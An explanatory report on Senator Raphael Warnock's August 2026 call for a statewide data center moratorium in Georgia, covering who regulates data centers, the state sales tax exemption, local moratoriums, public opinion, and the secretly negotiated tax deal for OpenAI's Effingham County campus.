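# Senator Raphael Warnock's August 2026 call for a data center moratorium in Georgia

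## What Warnock called for and who decides on data centers in Georgia

On Friday, August 28, 2026, U.S. Senator Raphael Warnock called for a moratorium, a temporary legal halt, on data center construction in Georgia. He spoke to reporters outside a Lutheran church in Guyton, a town in Effingham County about 30 miles northwest of Savannah. Earlier that day he had viewed the nearby site where OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, plans a $20 billion campus, and had met people who live around it. The halt would end for a project only if it met five conditions, which his office listed in *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*: no increase in water or electric bills because of the data center, no "sweetheart" tax giveaways, no nondisclosure agreements, no air or water pollution, and no ambiguity about noise and light. His main grievance was secrecy. OpenAI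 had announced the campus on July 22, after talks that only a few county officials knew about. Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility, agreed to supply the site the day before Warnock's visit, according to WSB-TV's *After giant Georgia data center approval, Warnock pushes for state moratorium*.

Warnock, a Democrat and Baptist pastor raised in Savannah, has served in the Senate since January 2021. He won a full six-year term in 2022, so he was not on the ballot in 2026.

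Warnock was appealing to the people who vote on rezonings, county tax deals, power contracts and state laws. As a U.S. senator, he has no vote on any of these, so his call did not require anyone in Georgia to act.

### Data centers and the power they draw

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and their storage devices, network equipment, cooling systems and backup generators. Data centers long predate the AI boom, and they also handle photo storage, video streaming and online shopping. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service report (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), sets the minimum for a "hyperscale" center at 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet. Some cover a million square feet or more. OpenAI's Georgia campus would cover 4.4 million square feet, according to *Warnock blasts OpenAI, Effingham for doing data center deal 'in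 the dark'* (Swartz, 2026).

Counts of data centers depend heavily on the definition. Wiseman (2026), of Penn State's Center for Energy Law and Policy, notes that the term can cover anything from several servers in a closet-sized space to a hyperscale facility, and cites a commercial tracker that showed 276 data centers in Georgia in September 2026. A Georgia General Assembly bill, the *Data Center Impact Assessment and Development Moratorium Act of 2026* (2026), gave a figure of about 93, even counting projects still in planning. A moratorium has to define "data center" and probably set a minimum size, but Warnock's five conditions do neither.

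AI is a large part of why companies are building so many data centers. Training an AI model means passing enormous quantities of data through it and repeatedly adjusting it, using thousands of specialized chips working together. Running the finished model to answer queries, called inference, uses similar chips. AI servers draw more electricity than conventional ones. Wiseman reports that servers used for training typically run about 80 percent of the time, compared with an assumed 40 percent for inference. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the building must remove. Lawson and colleagues attribute roughly half of a data center's electricity demand to computing equipment and typically another 40 percent to cooling.

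Engineers measure this demand in megawatts (MW), the rate at which a site draws power. Wiseman estimates that 1 MW of continuous supply can power around 400 to 600 homes, so 10 MW would serve a small town of 4,000 to 6,000 homes. OpenAI's campus, at 3.2 gigawatts (3,200 MW), would draw as much power as 1.3 to 1.9 million homes. Senator Warnock's office used a higher figure of 2.3 million homes, or about 720 per megawatt. Both figures are rough because household use varies widely by region.

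Swartz offers a steadier comparison, to three of the four reactors at Plant Vogtle, Georgia Power's nuclear plant. If the campus ran at full load all year, it would use about 28 terawatt-hours, a seventh of the 192 terawatt-hours that Lawson and colleagues report for all U.S. data centers in 2024. Actual use would be lower, because no data center runs at full load all year.

### A pause and a ban

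A data center moratorium in Georgia usually means that a city or county refuses to accept, process or approve applications for data centers for a set period while officials study the subject and write rules. At least 12 Georgia jurisdictions had adopted one by June 2026, according to *Freeze, Study, Regulate, Repeat* (Schrock, Benatar et al., 2026), an overview for developers by the law firm Thompson Hine. Floyd County approved a moratorium of 80 days and Carroll County one of 12 months, while Decatur County set no end date.

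A ban is a standing rule that prohibits data centers. Near the OpenAI site, Savannah approved a 155-day moratorium in August 2026, whereas Richmond Hill officials said their development ordinance already prohibited data centers (Jones, 2026, *Warnock calls for Georgia data center moratorium*). News stories sometimes blur the two. The summary of *Coastal Georgia data center lockdown?* (Van Brimmer, 2026), for instance, called Savannah's measure a "temporary ban". A developer can wait out a moratorium and apply afterwards, perhaps under stricter rules, but under a ban it has to persuade the city to change its code. The difference is smaller when a moratorium has no end date, or when officials keep extending it, as DeKalb and Gordon counties have extended theirs.

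States can also pause development at any step they control. Lawson and colleagues describe two cases from the weeks before Warnock spoke. New York suspended state environmental permits for new hyperscale centers for up to a year, the first statewide moratorium of its kind. Texas's governor ordered a pause until officials had audited the data centers seeking to connect to the state's main grid.

Warnock called for a halt to construction, whereas local moratoriums stop applications. His moratorium would end when certain conditions were met rather than on a set date. For a company that could not meet them, it would work much like a ban.

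### Local governments and development authorities

Decisions about whether and where to build data centers start with zoning, the rules that divide land into districts and specify what owners may put in each. Georgia's constitution says each county and city "may exercise the power of zoning" (Justia, *Article IX. Counties and Municipal Corporations*). The legislature may set procedures for using that power.

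How much say the public gets depends on the local code. If the code lists data centers as a permitted use in an industrial district, a developer can build one there by right, without a rezoning or special permit and therefore without a public hearing on whether it belongs on the site. Local staff check the plans against the code and issue the building permits. If the code requires a special permit, elected officials vote on each project. Schrock and colleagues found both approaches in Georgia. In Atlanta, the city council's zoning committee had advanced legislation to require special permits for all new data centers.

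Recruiting companies is a separate job that usually falls to an industrial development authority (IDA), a public body that markets sites and can negotiate tax terms. Georgia's constitution lets a local government reduce a company's property tax by agreement only in very limited circumstances, as the law firm Hunton's *The Georgia Developer's Toolkit* explains. An authority can achieve much the same result by taking legal title to the land and equipment and leasing them back to the company. The authority's title is not taxed, and the company has an option to buy the property back for $1, according to a flowchart in Seyfarth Shaw's *How Georgia Abates Property Taxes* (2015).

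The company then commonly makes a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT), an agreed yearly sum that replaces ordinary property tax for a set period. Troup County used PILOTs to attract Kia's car plant and several of its suppliers. In Valley Times-News' *Officials talk about PILOT program*, a local development official says the company pays a smaller percentage of what the tax would have been, and the payment rises over the term. A PILOT can therefore bring a county far more than vacant land did and still be a large discount, so whether it is a "sweetheart" deal depends on which comparison one makes.

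Much of this bargaining can happen before the public knows who the company is. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) binds local officials to keep a company's plans confidential. Seyfarth Shaw's flowchart indicates that an authority may approve a memorandum of understanding under a code name, although the company must accept it under its real name. Brandt Herndon, chief executive of the Effingham County IDA, told Swartz that authorities need confidentiality to compete for projects. This argument has some merit, since a company can take its investment to another county. But where a site also allows data centers by right, an NDA can leave residents without a hearing on the use before or after the deal.

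### The state, the utility regulator and Congress

Large projects also go through a state-mandated review, the Development of Regional Impact (DRI) process, in which regional planners study effects that cross local boundaries. Data centers did not fit any DRI category until November 2025, when the board of the Georgia Department of Community Affairs, which runs the process, adopted rules for them (AJC, 2025). Compute Law Blog reads those rules as requiring a review for any data center in Georgia that exceeds 500,000 square feet or covers more than 200 acres, with a lower threshold in the more built-up parts of the Atlanta region. The review produces information and advice. It cannot stop a project, and the agency regards it as a means of communication for local officials rather than a regulatory tool, according to Route Fifty's *Data center 'gold rush' pits local officials' hunt for new revenue*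 (2026).

The state has stronger powers through taxes, permits and legislation. The legislature can repeal or suspend data centers' exemption from state sales and use tax if the governor does not veto the change. Governor Brian Kemp, a Republican, vetoed a two-year suspension in 2024. State environmental officials issue permits for large water withdrawals, with a threshold of 100,000 gallons a day, according to Compute Law Blog. Lawmakers could also halt development by statute, as the 2026 moratorium bill proposed. The session ended without any new rules on data centers, the Statesboro Herald (2026) reported.

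The elected members of the Public Service Commission (PSC) regulate Georgia Power's rates, its power plants and its rules for very large customers. Unlike many parts of the country, the Southeast has no regional grid operator to share this work, so the commission's decisions matter more than usual. In 2025 the commission approved a rule that lets the utility charge new data centers in a way meant to keep their costs from falling on other customers (Georgia Public Service Commission, *PSC Approves Rule to Allow New Power Usage Terms for Data Centers*, 2025). That December it voted unanimously for what the public broadcaster GPB (2025) called an "unprecedented expansion" of Georgia Power's ability to generate and sell electricity.

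The commission does not approve data centers themselves. According to the headline of CBS News' *Sen. Warnock calls for statewide data center moratorium* (2026), regulators had approved the OpenAI facility, but Jones reported that they had approved the contract to supply it with power. Under the constitution's home rule provisions, counties can regulate businesses that the PSC regulates only as far as the law already authorizes. A county can refuse a site, but it has no control over what Georgia Power charges.

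FOX 5 Atlanta's *Warnock, Kemp clash over Georgia data center boom* quotes Kemp, who opposed Warnock's idea, as saying that "the locals" make decisions about data centers. Local governments do control land use and do most of the bargaining over property tax, but state officials control the sales tax exemption and the power supply, both of which affect people far from any particular site.

Congress is the only one of these bodies in which Warnock has a vote. Federal law leaves most decisions about siting power plants to the states, and federal agencies deal mainly with pollution standards, wildlife and the interstate grid. Congress could go further, and Lawson and colleagues list two bills, S. 4214 and H.R. 9442, that would stop data center construction nationwide until new laws protected other customers from higher electricity costs, among other things. Both were still pending when Warnock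 went to Guyton, where he called Congress "feckless" and said it was "moving too slowly", according to The Current GA. He and Georgia's other senator, Jon Ossoff, had also asked federal officials to protect consumers from water shortages and rising power bills, and had received no response.

In August 2026, few Georgia officeholders with statewide power were receptive to a moratorium. Kemp had largely embraced the data center industry, and Republicans had blocked attempts to pause its tax breaks in each of the previous two years (Hansen, 2026, *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?*). The November elections changed who holds several of these offices. Keisha Lance Bottoms, the Democratic governor-elect, had campaigned on a pause, and Democrats won control of the State House. Shelia Edwards, newly elected to the Public Service Commission, said a moratorium should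 last longer than a year (WSB-TV, 2026, *Newly elected PSC member supports data center moratorium*).

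## How Georgia became a data center hub, 2018 to mid-2026

In 2022 the Atlanta area ranked sixth among data center markets. By 2025 it was the second largest in the world, according to figures from the real estate firm CBRE in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Centers in Georgia*. In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, a University of Georgia study for the state auditor, Justice and Shepherd (2025) attribute the growth to good network connections, plentiful power, competitive construction costs, and rising demand from AI and cloud computing. Georgia also gave the industry a large tax break. By 2026 the Republican-controlled state Senate was voting to end it, and dozens of cities and counties had stopped taking applications for data centers.

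### The sales tax exemption

The legislature created the exemption in 2018. Switch, a data center company that built a campus near Atlanta, had lobbied for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break*. Qualifying companies pay no state or local sales and use tax on servers, related equipment and some construction materials. The state tax is 4 percent and local taxes average about 3.5 percent, so a company saves roughly $75 million on every $1 billion of exempt purchases. The savings continue after the building opens because about a fifth of the equipment needs replacing each year, according to industry sources used for the revenue estimates in *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 410* (Griffin and Dunn, 2026).

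To qualify for the exemption, a data center must meet minimums for investment and new jobs, which depend on the county's population. In a county of more than 50,000 people, the minimums are $250 million and 25 jobs. In a county of fewer than 30,000, a 2022 law cut them from $100 million and 20 jobs to $25 million and five jobs. The exemption was partly meant to draw data centers to rural counties, but most of Georgia's data centers are still in greater Atlanta.

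The 2022 law also extended the exemption by three years. Justice and Shepherd give the expiry date as 2033, but Governor Brian Kemp and the state's fiscal notes put it at the end of 2031. An older exemption, for companies in certain industries that buy more than $15 million of computer equipment, overlaps with this one and runs until the end of 2028.

The cost rose quickly. Justice and Shepherd estimate that the 2018 exemption cost the state $10 million in revenue in 2020 and $474 million in 2025, and they project $867 million for 2030. In early 2026, the governor's budget office raised its own estimate for the fiscal year ending that June from $327 million to $2.5 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia's sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). Justice and Shepherd count only state revenue lost to the 2018 exemption, whereas the budget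 office also includes the older exemption and lost local taxes. The watchdog group Good Jobs First found that local governments alone stood to lose $1.1 billion in 2026, according to AutoInformed's *Data center tax abatements threaten state budgets and you*.

The exemption's value to Georgia depends largely on how many data centers would have come without it. A 2022 evaluation used an assumption of only 10 percent, taken from a study of Virginia. Justice and Shepherd had better data, including state records on 34 data centers that used the exemption or had applied for it. Their statistical model also accounted for competing tax breaks in neighboring states, and they concluded that 70 percent of construction would have happened anyway. On that basis, the activity that the exemption added brought the state about $42 million in tax revenue in 2025, or nine cents for each dollar it gave up.

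The exemption looks better as a stimulus to the wider economy. Justice and Shepherd estimate that from 2018 to 2030 each dollar of revenue lost to the exemption adds about $2.86 to the state's economy, compared with $1.32 if the state had collected the dollar and spent it on public services. But most of that $2.86 is private income, which does not help the legislature balance the state budget. They also warn that repeal could make companies wary of long-term investment in Georgia.

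State auditors confused this debate by first overstating how many jobs the exemption created. In their first summary of the study, released on Christmas Eve 2025, they credited it with 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 jobs running data centers. In January they cut those figures to 8,505 and 1,641 without explanation, according to Capitol Beat's *Error in state auditors data center review inflated job production* (2026). But the new figures are 30 percent of the old ones, the same share of construction that Justice and Shepherd attribute to the exemption. The auditors had apparently first credited the exemption with every data center job in the state.

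The industry's main answer on cost is that local property taxes make up for lost sales tax. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data center operator Equinix, called it "a tax sourcing question" in an interview with the Journal-Constitution. The revised summary, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), offers some support with the example of a representative three-building complex in metro Atlanta. The complex, worth more than $2 billion, would owe $33.6 million in property tax before local tax breaks and $27.8 million after them. The mayor of Covington, a city east of Atlanta, has said an Amazon complex could bring in enough to exempt owner-occupied homes from city property tax altogether, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026).

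These gains go to the places that host data centers, but the whole state bears the loss of state sales tax revenue. The gains also depend on accurate valuations, and critics have accused Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, of undervaluing data centers.

### The 2024 veto and the 2026 repeal bills

The first serious attempt to limit the exemption was House Bill 1192, which passed in 2024 and would have stopped the state from issuing new exemption certificates for two years from July 1 of that year. All four sponsors were Republicans, according to LegiScan's *GA HB1192* (2024). Williams's *Kemp vetoes bill suspending data centers tax break* reported that the party's legislative leaders backed the bill because they thought data center growth was straining the electric grid. Environmental groups also supported it. Sierra Club's *Response to Gov. Kemp's veto of HB 1192* (2024) cited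 testimony that the exemption returned only 24 cents for every dollar lost.

Kemp vetoed the bill in May 2024 after the Georgia Chamber of Commerce urged him to. He objected mainly to its timing. In *2024 Session of the Georgia General Assembly Veto Messages*, Kemp (2024) wrote that the legislature had extended the exemption only two years earlier, that companies had invested in reliance on that extension, and that the "abrupt" July deadline would have affected customers of projects already in development. He added that the bill would inhibit "important infrastructure and job development". Greg LeRoy, head of Good Jobs First, said in ABC News' *Georgia lawmakers vowed to restrain tax breaks* that any special tax treatment creates "a self-interested lobby around it".

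In 2026 the Senate tried again, this time to help pay for tax cuts. In February it voted 32–18 for an income tax bill that would also have ended the exemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Senate Votes to Slash Income Tax, End Data Center Breaks* (2026). Senators also introduced two narrower bills. One, Senate Bill 408, would have moved the exemption's expiry forward by five years, to January 1, 2027. Griffin and Dunn (2026) estimated in *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 408* that 82 percent of the purchases would still have escaped tax under the older exemption until it expired at the end of 2028. The state would have gained at most $67 million in the first fiscal year.

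Senate Bill 410 closed both routes, and Griffin and Dunn estimated that it would bring the state as much as $479 million in the first year and local governments another $418 million. They assumed that existing certificates would end in January 2027. The bill the Senate passed on March 6 kept current exemptions in place through 2028 and 2031, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Legislature takes aim at data center tax breaks on Crossover Day* (2026). This would have reduced the early gains, but it largely answered Kemp's objection that companies had relied on the law.

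Kemp never had to decide on the repeal, because the House kept the data center exemption. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push* (2026) reported that the House agreed to repeal several other tax breaks to pay for income tax cuts. "It would've been nice to get it done," said Matt Brass, the Republican senator who led the repeal effort. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, had argued that repeal would signal that Georgia was "closed for business" and said the industry supported more than 176,000 jobs in the state. That is about five times the state auditors' uncorrected total, which already seemed to cover all data centers, so the coalition was probably counting much more indirect employment.

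Other data center bills failed in the same session, including a Democratic proposal to halt construction. According to Inside Climate News' *Bills to Protect Ratepayers From Data Centers Fail in Georgia Legislature*, lawmakers also dropped proposals to make companies disclose their water and electricity use and to stop local governments from signing NDAs that kept those figures secret. A ban on NDAs later became one of Warnock's five conditions.

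### How many data centers Georgia has

Justice and Shepherd, using a commercial database, reported 63 active data centers in Georgia in December 2025, with 35 more under construction and 249 announced. By July 2026 an online directory listed 229 in operation, according to Houston Home Journal's *Warner Robins Council approves data center moratorium for six months* (2026). New construction cannot explain the difference, since opening all 35 sites would have raised the first count to only 98. The directory probably includes many smaller sites.

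Warnock's figures for existing data centers are close to the directory's. His office's July press release, *Warnock Calls for Community Protections from Data Centers*, puts the total at 230, while his accompanying letter to the Environmental Protection Agency gives a range of 200 to 230. In August he said companies were already planning "hundreds" more, as quoted in The Current GA's *Warnock calls for data center moratorium in Georgia* (2026). The 249 announced projects in Justice and Shepherd's study roughly support that claim, although some may never open.

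The number of buildings is a poor guide to their effect. Justice and Shepherd project that the average data center in Georgia will have a capacity of about 68 MW by 2030. OpenAI's 3,200 MW campus would have the capacity of about 47 such data centers, but a directory could list it as one site.

### Local moratoriums and public opinion

While the legislature was debating taxes, local governments began pausing data center applications. Roswell, a suburb north of Atlanta, adopted an emergency moratorium in January 2026. It lasted 90 days, until April 12, and gave the city time to review its zoning rules and the burden on utilities, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Roswell approves temporary moratorium on new data centers* (2026). In February, Cobb County commissioners voted unanimously for a pause of up to 180 days, according to mjbommar's online tracker, *Georgia Moratoria*. The pause covered only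 land outside city limits, so cities in Cobb had to act for themselves.

In July, Marietta, one of those cities, stopped taking new data center applications until at least December 31, according to 95.5 WSB's *Marietta pauses new data center applications through end of year* (2026). Dozens of residents came to the council meeting, and many raised concerns about noise, the environment and utility rates. A developer had already proposed turning a storage facility into an 18 MW data center, and the council postponed discussion of that plan until August. Since the moratorium applied to new applications, it did not settle what would happen to this one.

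The zoning code in Warner Robins, a city in central Georgia, did not define data centers or regulate where they could go. On July 20 the council unanimously approved a six-month moratorium, which Mayor LaRhonda Patrick described as "us doing our homework." It covers applications for zoning, building permits, business licenses and conditional use permits.

Some objections at that meeting were to AI itself. One resident worried about police cameras that feed vehicle data into a searchable database. Another, a teacher, feared that children were relying on AI instead of learning to read. Neither city rules on noise, water and location nor Warnock's five conditions would do much to satisfy these two residents.

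Water use also became a grievance. Warnock's letter describes a data center in Fayetteville, south of Atlanta, that used nearly 30 million gallons without paying, partly because it had installed a connection that the local utility did not know about. The bill was about $150,000. Another data center asked for 9 million gallons a day, and local officials negotiated it down to 300,000. This happened during a record drought. In Coweta County, also south of Atlanta, residents were trying to force a referendum to block a campus of more than 800 acres.

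The number of local moratoriums grew quickly over the summer. Thompson Hine's overview found at least 12 by June. Warnock counted 24 cities and counties in his July 23 letter, from urban DeKalb to rural Crawford, and Georgia Public Broadcasting reported about 40 by late August. These figures come from different sources, and the first is a minimum, so they may exaggerate the speed of the increase. A few places had gone further than a pause, including Atlanta, which had banned data centers from most of the city, the Journal-Constitution reported.

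The best evidence of what Georgians thought comes from Emerson College Polling (2026), which surveyed 1,000 people in the state from February 28 to March 2, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Forty-seven percent of voters opposed data centers "in or near their community," and 31 percent supported them. Opposition was five points higher than in Emerson's national survey the previous December. Some of that gap may reflect the later date, because opinion was shifting across the country.

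National polls from later in the year found stronger opposition. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reported that 61 percent of American adults opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points since February and March. Warnock's office cited a figure of 70 percent from a national Gallup poll on data centers for AI. In *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026), Gallup warned that politicians who favored local projects were probably taking a risk. If opinion in Georgia moved with the rest of the country, a majority there opposed nearby data centers by August. It is unclear how many wanted a statewide halt, since people can object to a data center near their home and accept one in another county.

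*Rural Georgia voters unite against data centers* (Blankenship, 2026) found that both Republicans and Democrats opposed the projects two weeks before Warnock's visit to Guyton. Politicians disagreed more about the remedy. Keisha Lance Bottoms, then the Democratic nominee for governor, proposed a moratorium, which Kemp called a threat to the state's economy in June (Washington Examiner, *Kemp warns Lance Bottoms's anti-data center approach dangerous for Georgia*, 2026). Rick Jackson, who became the Republican nominee, did not propose a moratorium, but he wrote in the Journal-Constitution that no data center should win approval without local input, state guardrails and financial protections.

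## OpenAI's Effingham County project and how residents learned of it

Officials in Effingham County were privately negotiating with OpenAI over a 3.2 GW campus in the first half of 2026, while other cities and counties across Georgia were pausing data centers. The county has about 75,000 residents, twice as many as in 2000, and the highway to Savannah's port has attracted warehouses and small factories. Most residents first heard of the campus, called Project Camellia, on July 22, 2026, a day after the county's industrial development authority approved OpenAI's tax terms.

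### The land and its zoning

The site is part of the Savannah Gateway Industrial Hub, a 2,600-acre industrial park near the town of Rincon. The IDA condemned the land for industrial development and bought it from International Paper in 2006 for about $31 million, according to Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input*. The IDA lacked the staff and money to develop so large a tract, and in 2016 its board voted 7–1 to hand the job to OmniTRAX, a railroad operator, and the affiliated Broe Real Estate Group. The 75-year agreement lets Broe market the land, negotiate with companies and sign contracts on the authority's behalf. County commissioners get involved mainly at the end, when they review a project's site plan.

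In 2024 the county began modernizing its zoning code. It drew up a table showing which uses owners may build by right in each district and which need case-by-case conditions. The Current GA (2026) explained that on OpenAI's land, for example, self-storage is allowed by default but a container storage yard is not. The table listed data centers as a by-right use. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution dates the ten-page first version to late 2024. The Effingham Herald reported that commissioners approved data centers for light industrial districts in January 2025 and for heavy industrial districts that April.

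Whichever date is right, the listing came months before OpenAI contacted the county, so officials probably didn't write it for this project. County manager Tim Callanan says staff took a fairly standard list of uses and nobody asked them to include data centers. Residents have since sued, arguing that the county should have held a public hearing first.

The Journal-Constitution found only one public discussion of the subject, at a commissioners' retreat in February 2025, where Georgia Power presented its plans to generate more electricity for data centers statewide. The retreat was open to the public but took place in Atlanta.

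### Nine months of private talks

Georgia Power arranged the first meeting between OpenAI and the IDA on October 30, 2025, according to The Current GA's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026), which drew on more than 150 pages of records. That month, a utility representative had attended the commissioners' next retreat, on St. Simons Island, and shown them how much revenue a data center might bring.

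OpenAI then negotiated simultaneously with the IDA over taxes, Georgia Power over electricity and Broe over land, and it needed all three agreements. By early 2026 Brandt Herndon, the IDA's chief executive, was talking to the company by video several times a week. Officials took care to put little in writing. In February they told other key local figures about the project, including the school superintendent, Yancy Ford, who was skeptical at first.

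Herndon, who had signed an NDA, acknowledged several inquiries from data center companies in the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Weighs Data Center Interest in Southeast Georgia* (2026), published that spring, but said the county was not actively recruiting them. County leaders said there were no concrete proposals. That may have been true, since OpenAI reportedly made no written offer until about late June. But the IDA had been talking to the company for roughly six months, so the statement would have misled most readers. Kristen Stampfer, a resident of neighboring Bulloch County, had heard rumors and asked Effingham for records. The county found none, and the IDA denied the rumors.

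In May, OpenAI and Georgia Power met Governor Kemp privately. That spring, a group of Effingham officials visited OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. The Current GA initially reported that OpenAI had paid for the trip. It later cited a person familiar with the arrangements who said officials had bought their own plane tickets and the IDA had paid for their hotels, but the outlet had not obtained records to confirm this. Roger Burdette, the commissioner whose district includes the site, said he had expected noise and few jobs but that the visit changed his mind.

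OpenAI released Herndon from his NDA on July 13. On July 20, county officials told the Effingham Herald that a deal was ready but insisted that the paper hold the story until after the IDA voted. The IDA voted the next day, a Tuesday, two days earlier than usual. Two people familiar with the planning said the company had chosen the date.

Few people could have known about the meeting. The IDA emailed a notice to seven people three business days ahead, with an agenda that listed only a code name, "Project Gateway". It posted a notice on its building but not on its website or Facebook page. The local weekly newspaper had just gone to press and would not publish again until the day after the vote. Three people from OpenAI attended, but no one from the general public did, and the board approved the deal unanimously. Georgia law requires a week's notice for regular meetings but allows less for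 meetings outside the normal schedule. Herndon said that all the board's meetings were open, as the law requires, and that few people ever came.

### Two accounts of the secrecy

Herndon estimates that about 75 percent of the companies the IDA deals with require an NDA. He told the Effingham Herald that development authorities in every state work this way. The Journal-Constitution gives some of the usual reasons: publicity can raise land prices, affect a company's share price or unsettle its existing operations. OpenAI was also comparing several sites and wanted to protect its bargaining position.

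The argument about land prices is weak here because the IDA already owned the site and Broe controlled its development. Competition with other places is a better reason. Burdette told angry residents, "We didn't want to scare them away," according to The Current GA's *As Effingham County data center plan advances, next step is state evaluation* (2026).

Residents reply that the NDAs covered OpenAI's project, not data centers in general. Bulloch County had adopted a moratorium and scheduled a public hearing that spring without any proposal to consider, and Effingham could have held the same debate without naming a company. Callanan disagrees. He told the Journal-Constitution that the county's industrial zoning rules were "stronger than everyone else's", so officials were confident the rules would protect the community if a data center came. But strict rules on buffers do not address the objection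 of residents who did not want a data center there at all, and the by-right zoning had already removed the hearing where they would normally have raised it.

The NDAs only partly explain the officials' silence. Burdette and others who knew about the talks had not signed one but still kept quiet. Herndon was free to speak for eight days before the vote. The ban on NDAs that Warnock wanted would not by itself have required any of them to tell the public.

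The Effingham Herald's *Effingham Residents Press Commissioners Over OpenAI Data Center* reported that Burdette eventually conceded the point at an August 29 meeting, after residents had questioned commissioners for hours. "I was wrong," he said of the lack of transparency, adding that he would do it differently if he had another chance.

### What OpenAI plans to build

The campus would have four buildings totaling 4.4 million square feet (about 101 acres) on a site of roughly 1,400 acres. Callanan says the alternative was probably about 8 million square feet of warehouses, with far more truck traffic. OpenAI plans to start construction in early 2027, and Georgia Power is to deliver electricity in phases from 2028 to 2032. In return, OpenAI has agreed to cut its demand by up to 1 GW when the grid is under strain.

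The project's cost is usually given as $20 billion, though Baxtel's *OpenAI*, an entry in an industry database, puts it at between $20 billion and "upwards of $30 billion". The lower figure matches the 26-page memorandum of understanding that the IDA signed with Octans GA LLC, OpenAI's local affiliate. The memorandum requires the company to invest $4 billion and create 80 jobs in each of five phases between 2028 and 2034.

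The project would create 400 permanent jobs, or one for every $50 million invested. The jobs must pay an average of at least $80,000 a year, but the Journal-Constitution found no requirement for health insurance or pensions, and employees of outside contractors count toward the total. OpenAI expects to need at least 1,000 people eventually, many of them earning over $100,000. Construction would employ thousands more for several years.

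OpenAI made further promises in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). It would spend $80 million over the life of the project on community benefits in areas such as schools, health care, public safety and housing. It also offered up to $71 million in credits for Codex, its coding tool, at $100 per eligible college student in Georgia. An independent firm would audit the company's commitments every year and publish the results. A "Georgia Community Compact", drawn up after talks with residents, would turn local priorities into specific commitments.

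These promises are less secure than the jobs and investment. The Current GA reported that the memorandum does not include the $80 million. A person familiar with the talks said that OpenAI had first offered $20 million and suddenly raised the figure near the end. An audit can reveal a broken promise but cannot make the company pay, so enforcement largely depends on whether the compact becomes a binding contract, and with whom.

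### The payment in lieu of taxes

OpenAI's PILOT would cover its buildings and equipment for 15 years, and the county, the schools and other local bodies would share the payments. The Current GA's *Effingham promises homeowner tax breaks from part of OpenAI windfall* (2026) noted that, to set this up, the IDA would have to take back legal title to land it had just sold to OpenAI, though not control of it.

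The payment is half of what ordinary property tax would be. Georgia taxes property on 40 percent of its appraised value, known as its assessed value. Tax rates are in mills, and one mill is $1 for every $1,000 of assessed value. Suppose that OpenAI finishes one $4 billion phase and the county appraises it at full cost:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Appraised value | $4 billion |
| Assessed value (40 percent) | $1.6 billion |
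| Ordinary tax at 32 mills | $51.2 million a year |
| PILOT payment (half) | $25.6 million a year |

Five such phases would bring in $128 million a year if they all kept their full value.

The Journal-Constitution describes the payment as 50 percent of the property's *appraised* value at the 2026 tax rate. Taken literally, this would cost OpenAI $64 million a year on the same phase, a quarter more than the normal tax bill. The Current GA describes a 50 percent discount on that bill, which makes more sense for a tax break.

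The county's forecasts also fit the discount. *Georgia County Official Says Data Center Will Cut Property Taxes* (Jarrett, 2026) reports that Callanan expects OpenAI to pay the schools $39 million in 2032. At the schools' rate of about 18 mills, this implies property appraised at about $10.8 billion, which is plausible for a campus that is still unfinished and whose older servers have lost value. The literal reading implies only about $4.3 billion, which looks too low after several years of construction.

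Herndon expects the payments to total about $870 million over 15 years, an average of $58 million a year. If they are half of the normal tax, the county and schools are giving up roughly the same amount, or about $2.2 million for each of the 400 required jobs. Both totals depend on appraisals. OpenAI may hire its own appraiser, subject to the county's approval. A valuation 10 percent lower would cut its payment by 10 percent.

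The IDA argues that local government will collect more with the discount than without it, partly because OpenAI will not benefit if local tax rates fall. The original memorandum fixed the company's rate at the 2026 level, but local governments then planned to cut that year's rate by six mills. On August 31 the IDA replaced the 2026 rate with a flat 32 mills, as the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Industrial Authority Approves OpenAI Tax Relief, $90M Deal* (2026) reported. Without this change, OpenAI's payments would have fallen by nearly a fifth. Even with it, OpenAI would pay half of 32 mills, or 16, while other property owners would pay about 26.

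The other reason is that Effingham's schools could lose state aid if a $20 billion campus joined the tax rolls. Georgia gives extra money to school systems that have a small tax base for their number of students. Keeping the campus off the rolls helped persuade Ford to support the deal. But the schools would gain only if the aid they kept exceeded the tax they gave up, which would be over $30 million in 2032. The aid also wouldn't replace the county government's own share of the tax.

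The better defense of the discount is that OpenAI might have gone elsewhere without it. Herndon said the IDA was not obliged to offer an incentive and did so partly because of the project's size. Aaron McLear, an OpenAI vice president, said the company chose Effingham for its utility infrastructure and existing zoning. McLear's explanation suggests a smaller discount might have been enough, although OpenAI had good reason to stress advantages other than the discount in public.

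### The promised tax cuts

Officials presented the project mainly as a way to lower homeowners' taxes. The Effingham County Industrial Development Authority's *Effingham County Leaders Announce Landmark OpenAI Data Center Investment* (2026) estimated that the average homeowner's property tax would fall by 40 percent. Callanan said the revenue could allow the county to carry out "Project Zero", its plan to abolish the county property tax on owner-occupied homes, "as early as next year".

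In late August the county, the schools and the IDA first proposed a much smaller combined cut of six mills, worth $720 a year on a $300,000 home. At 32 mills the tax on that home would be $3,840 before exemptions, so the cut is about 19 percent. Callanan told residents that the owner of a $350,000 home could save about $1,300, but six mills on 40 percent of that value is $840. He may have been including other relief.

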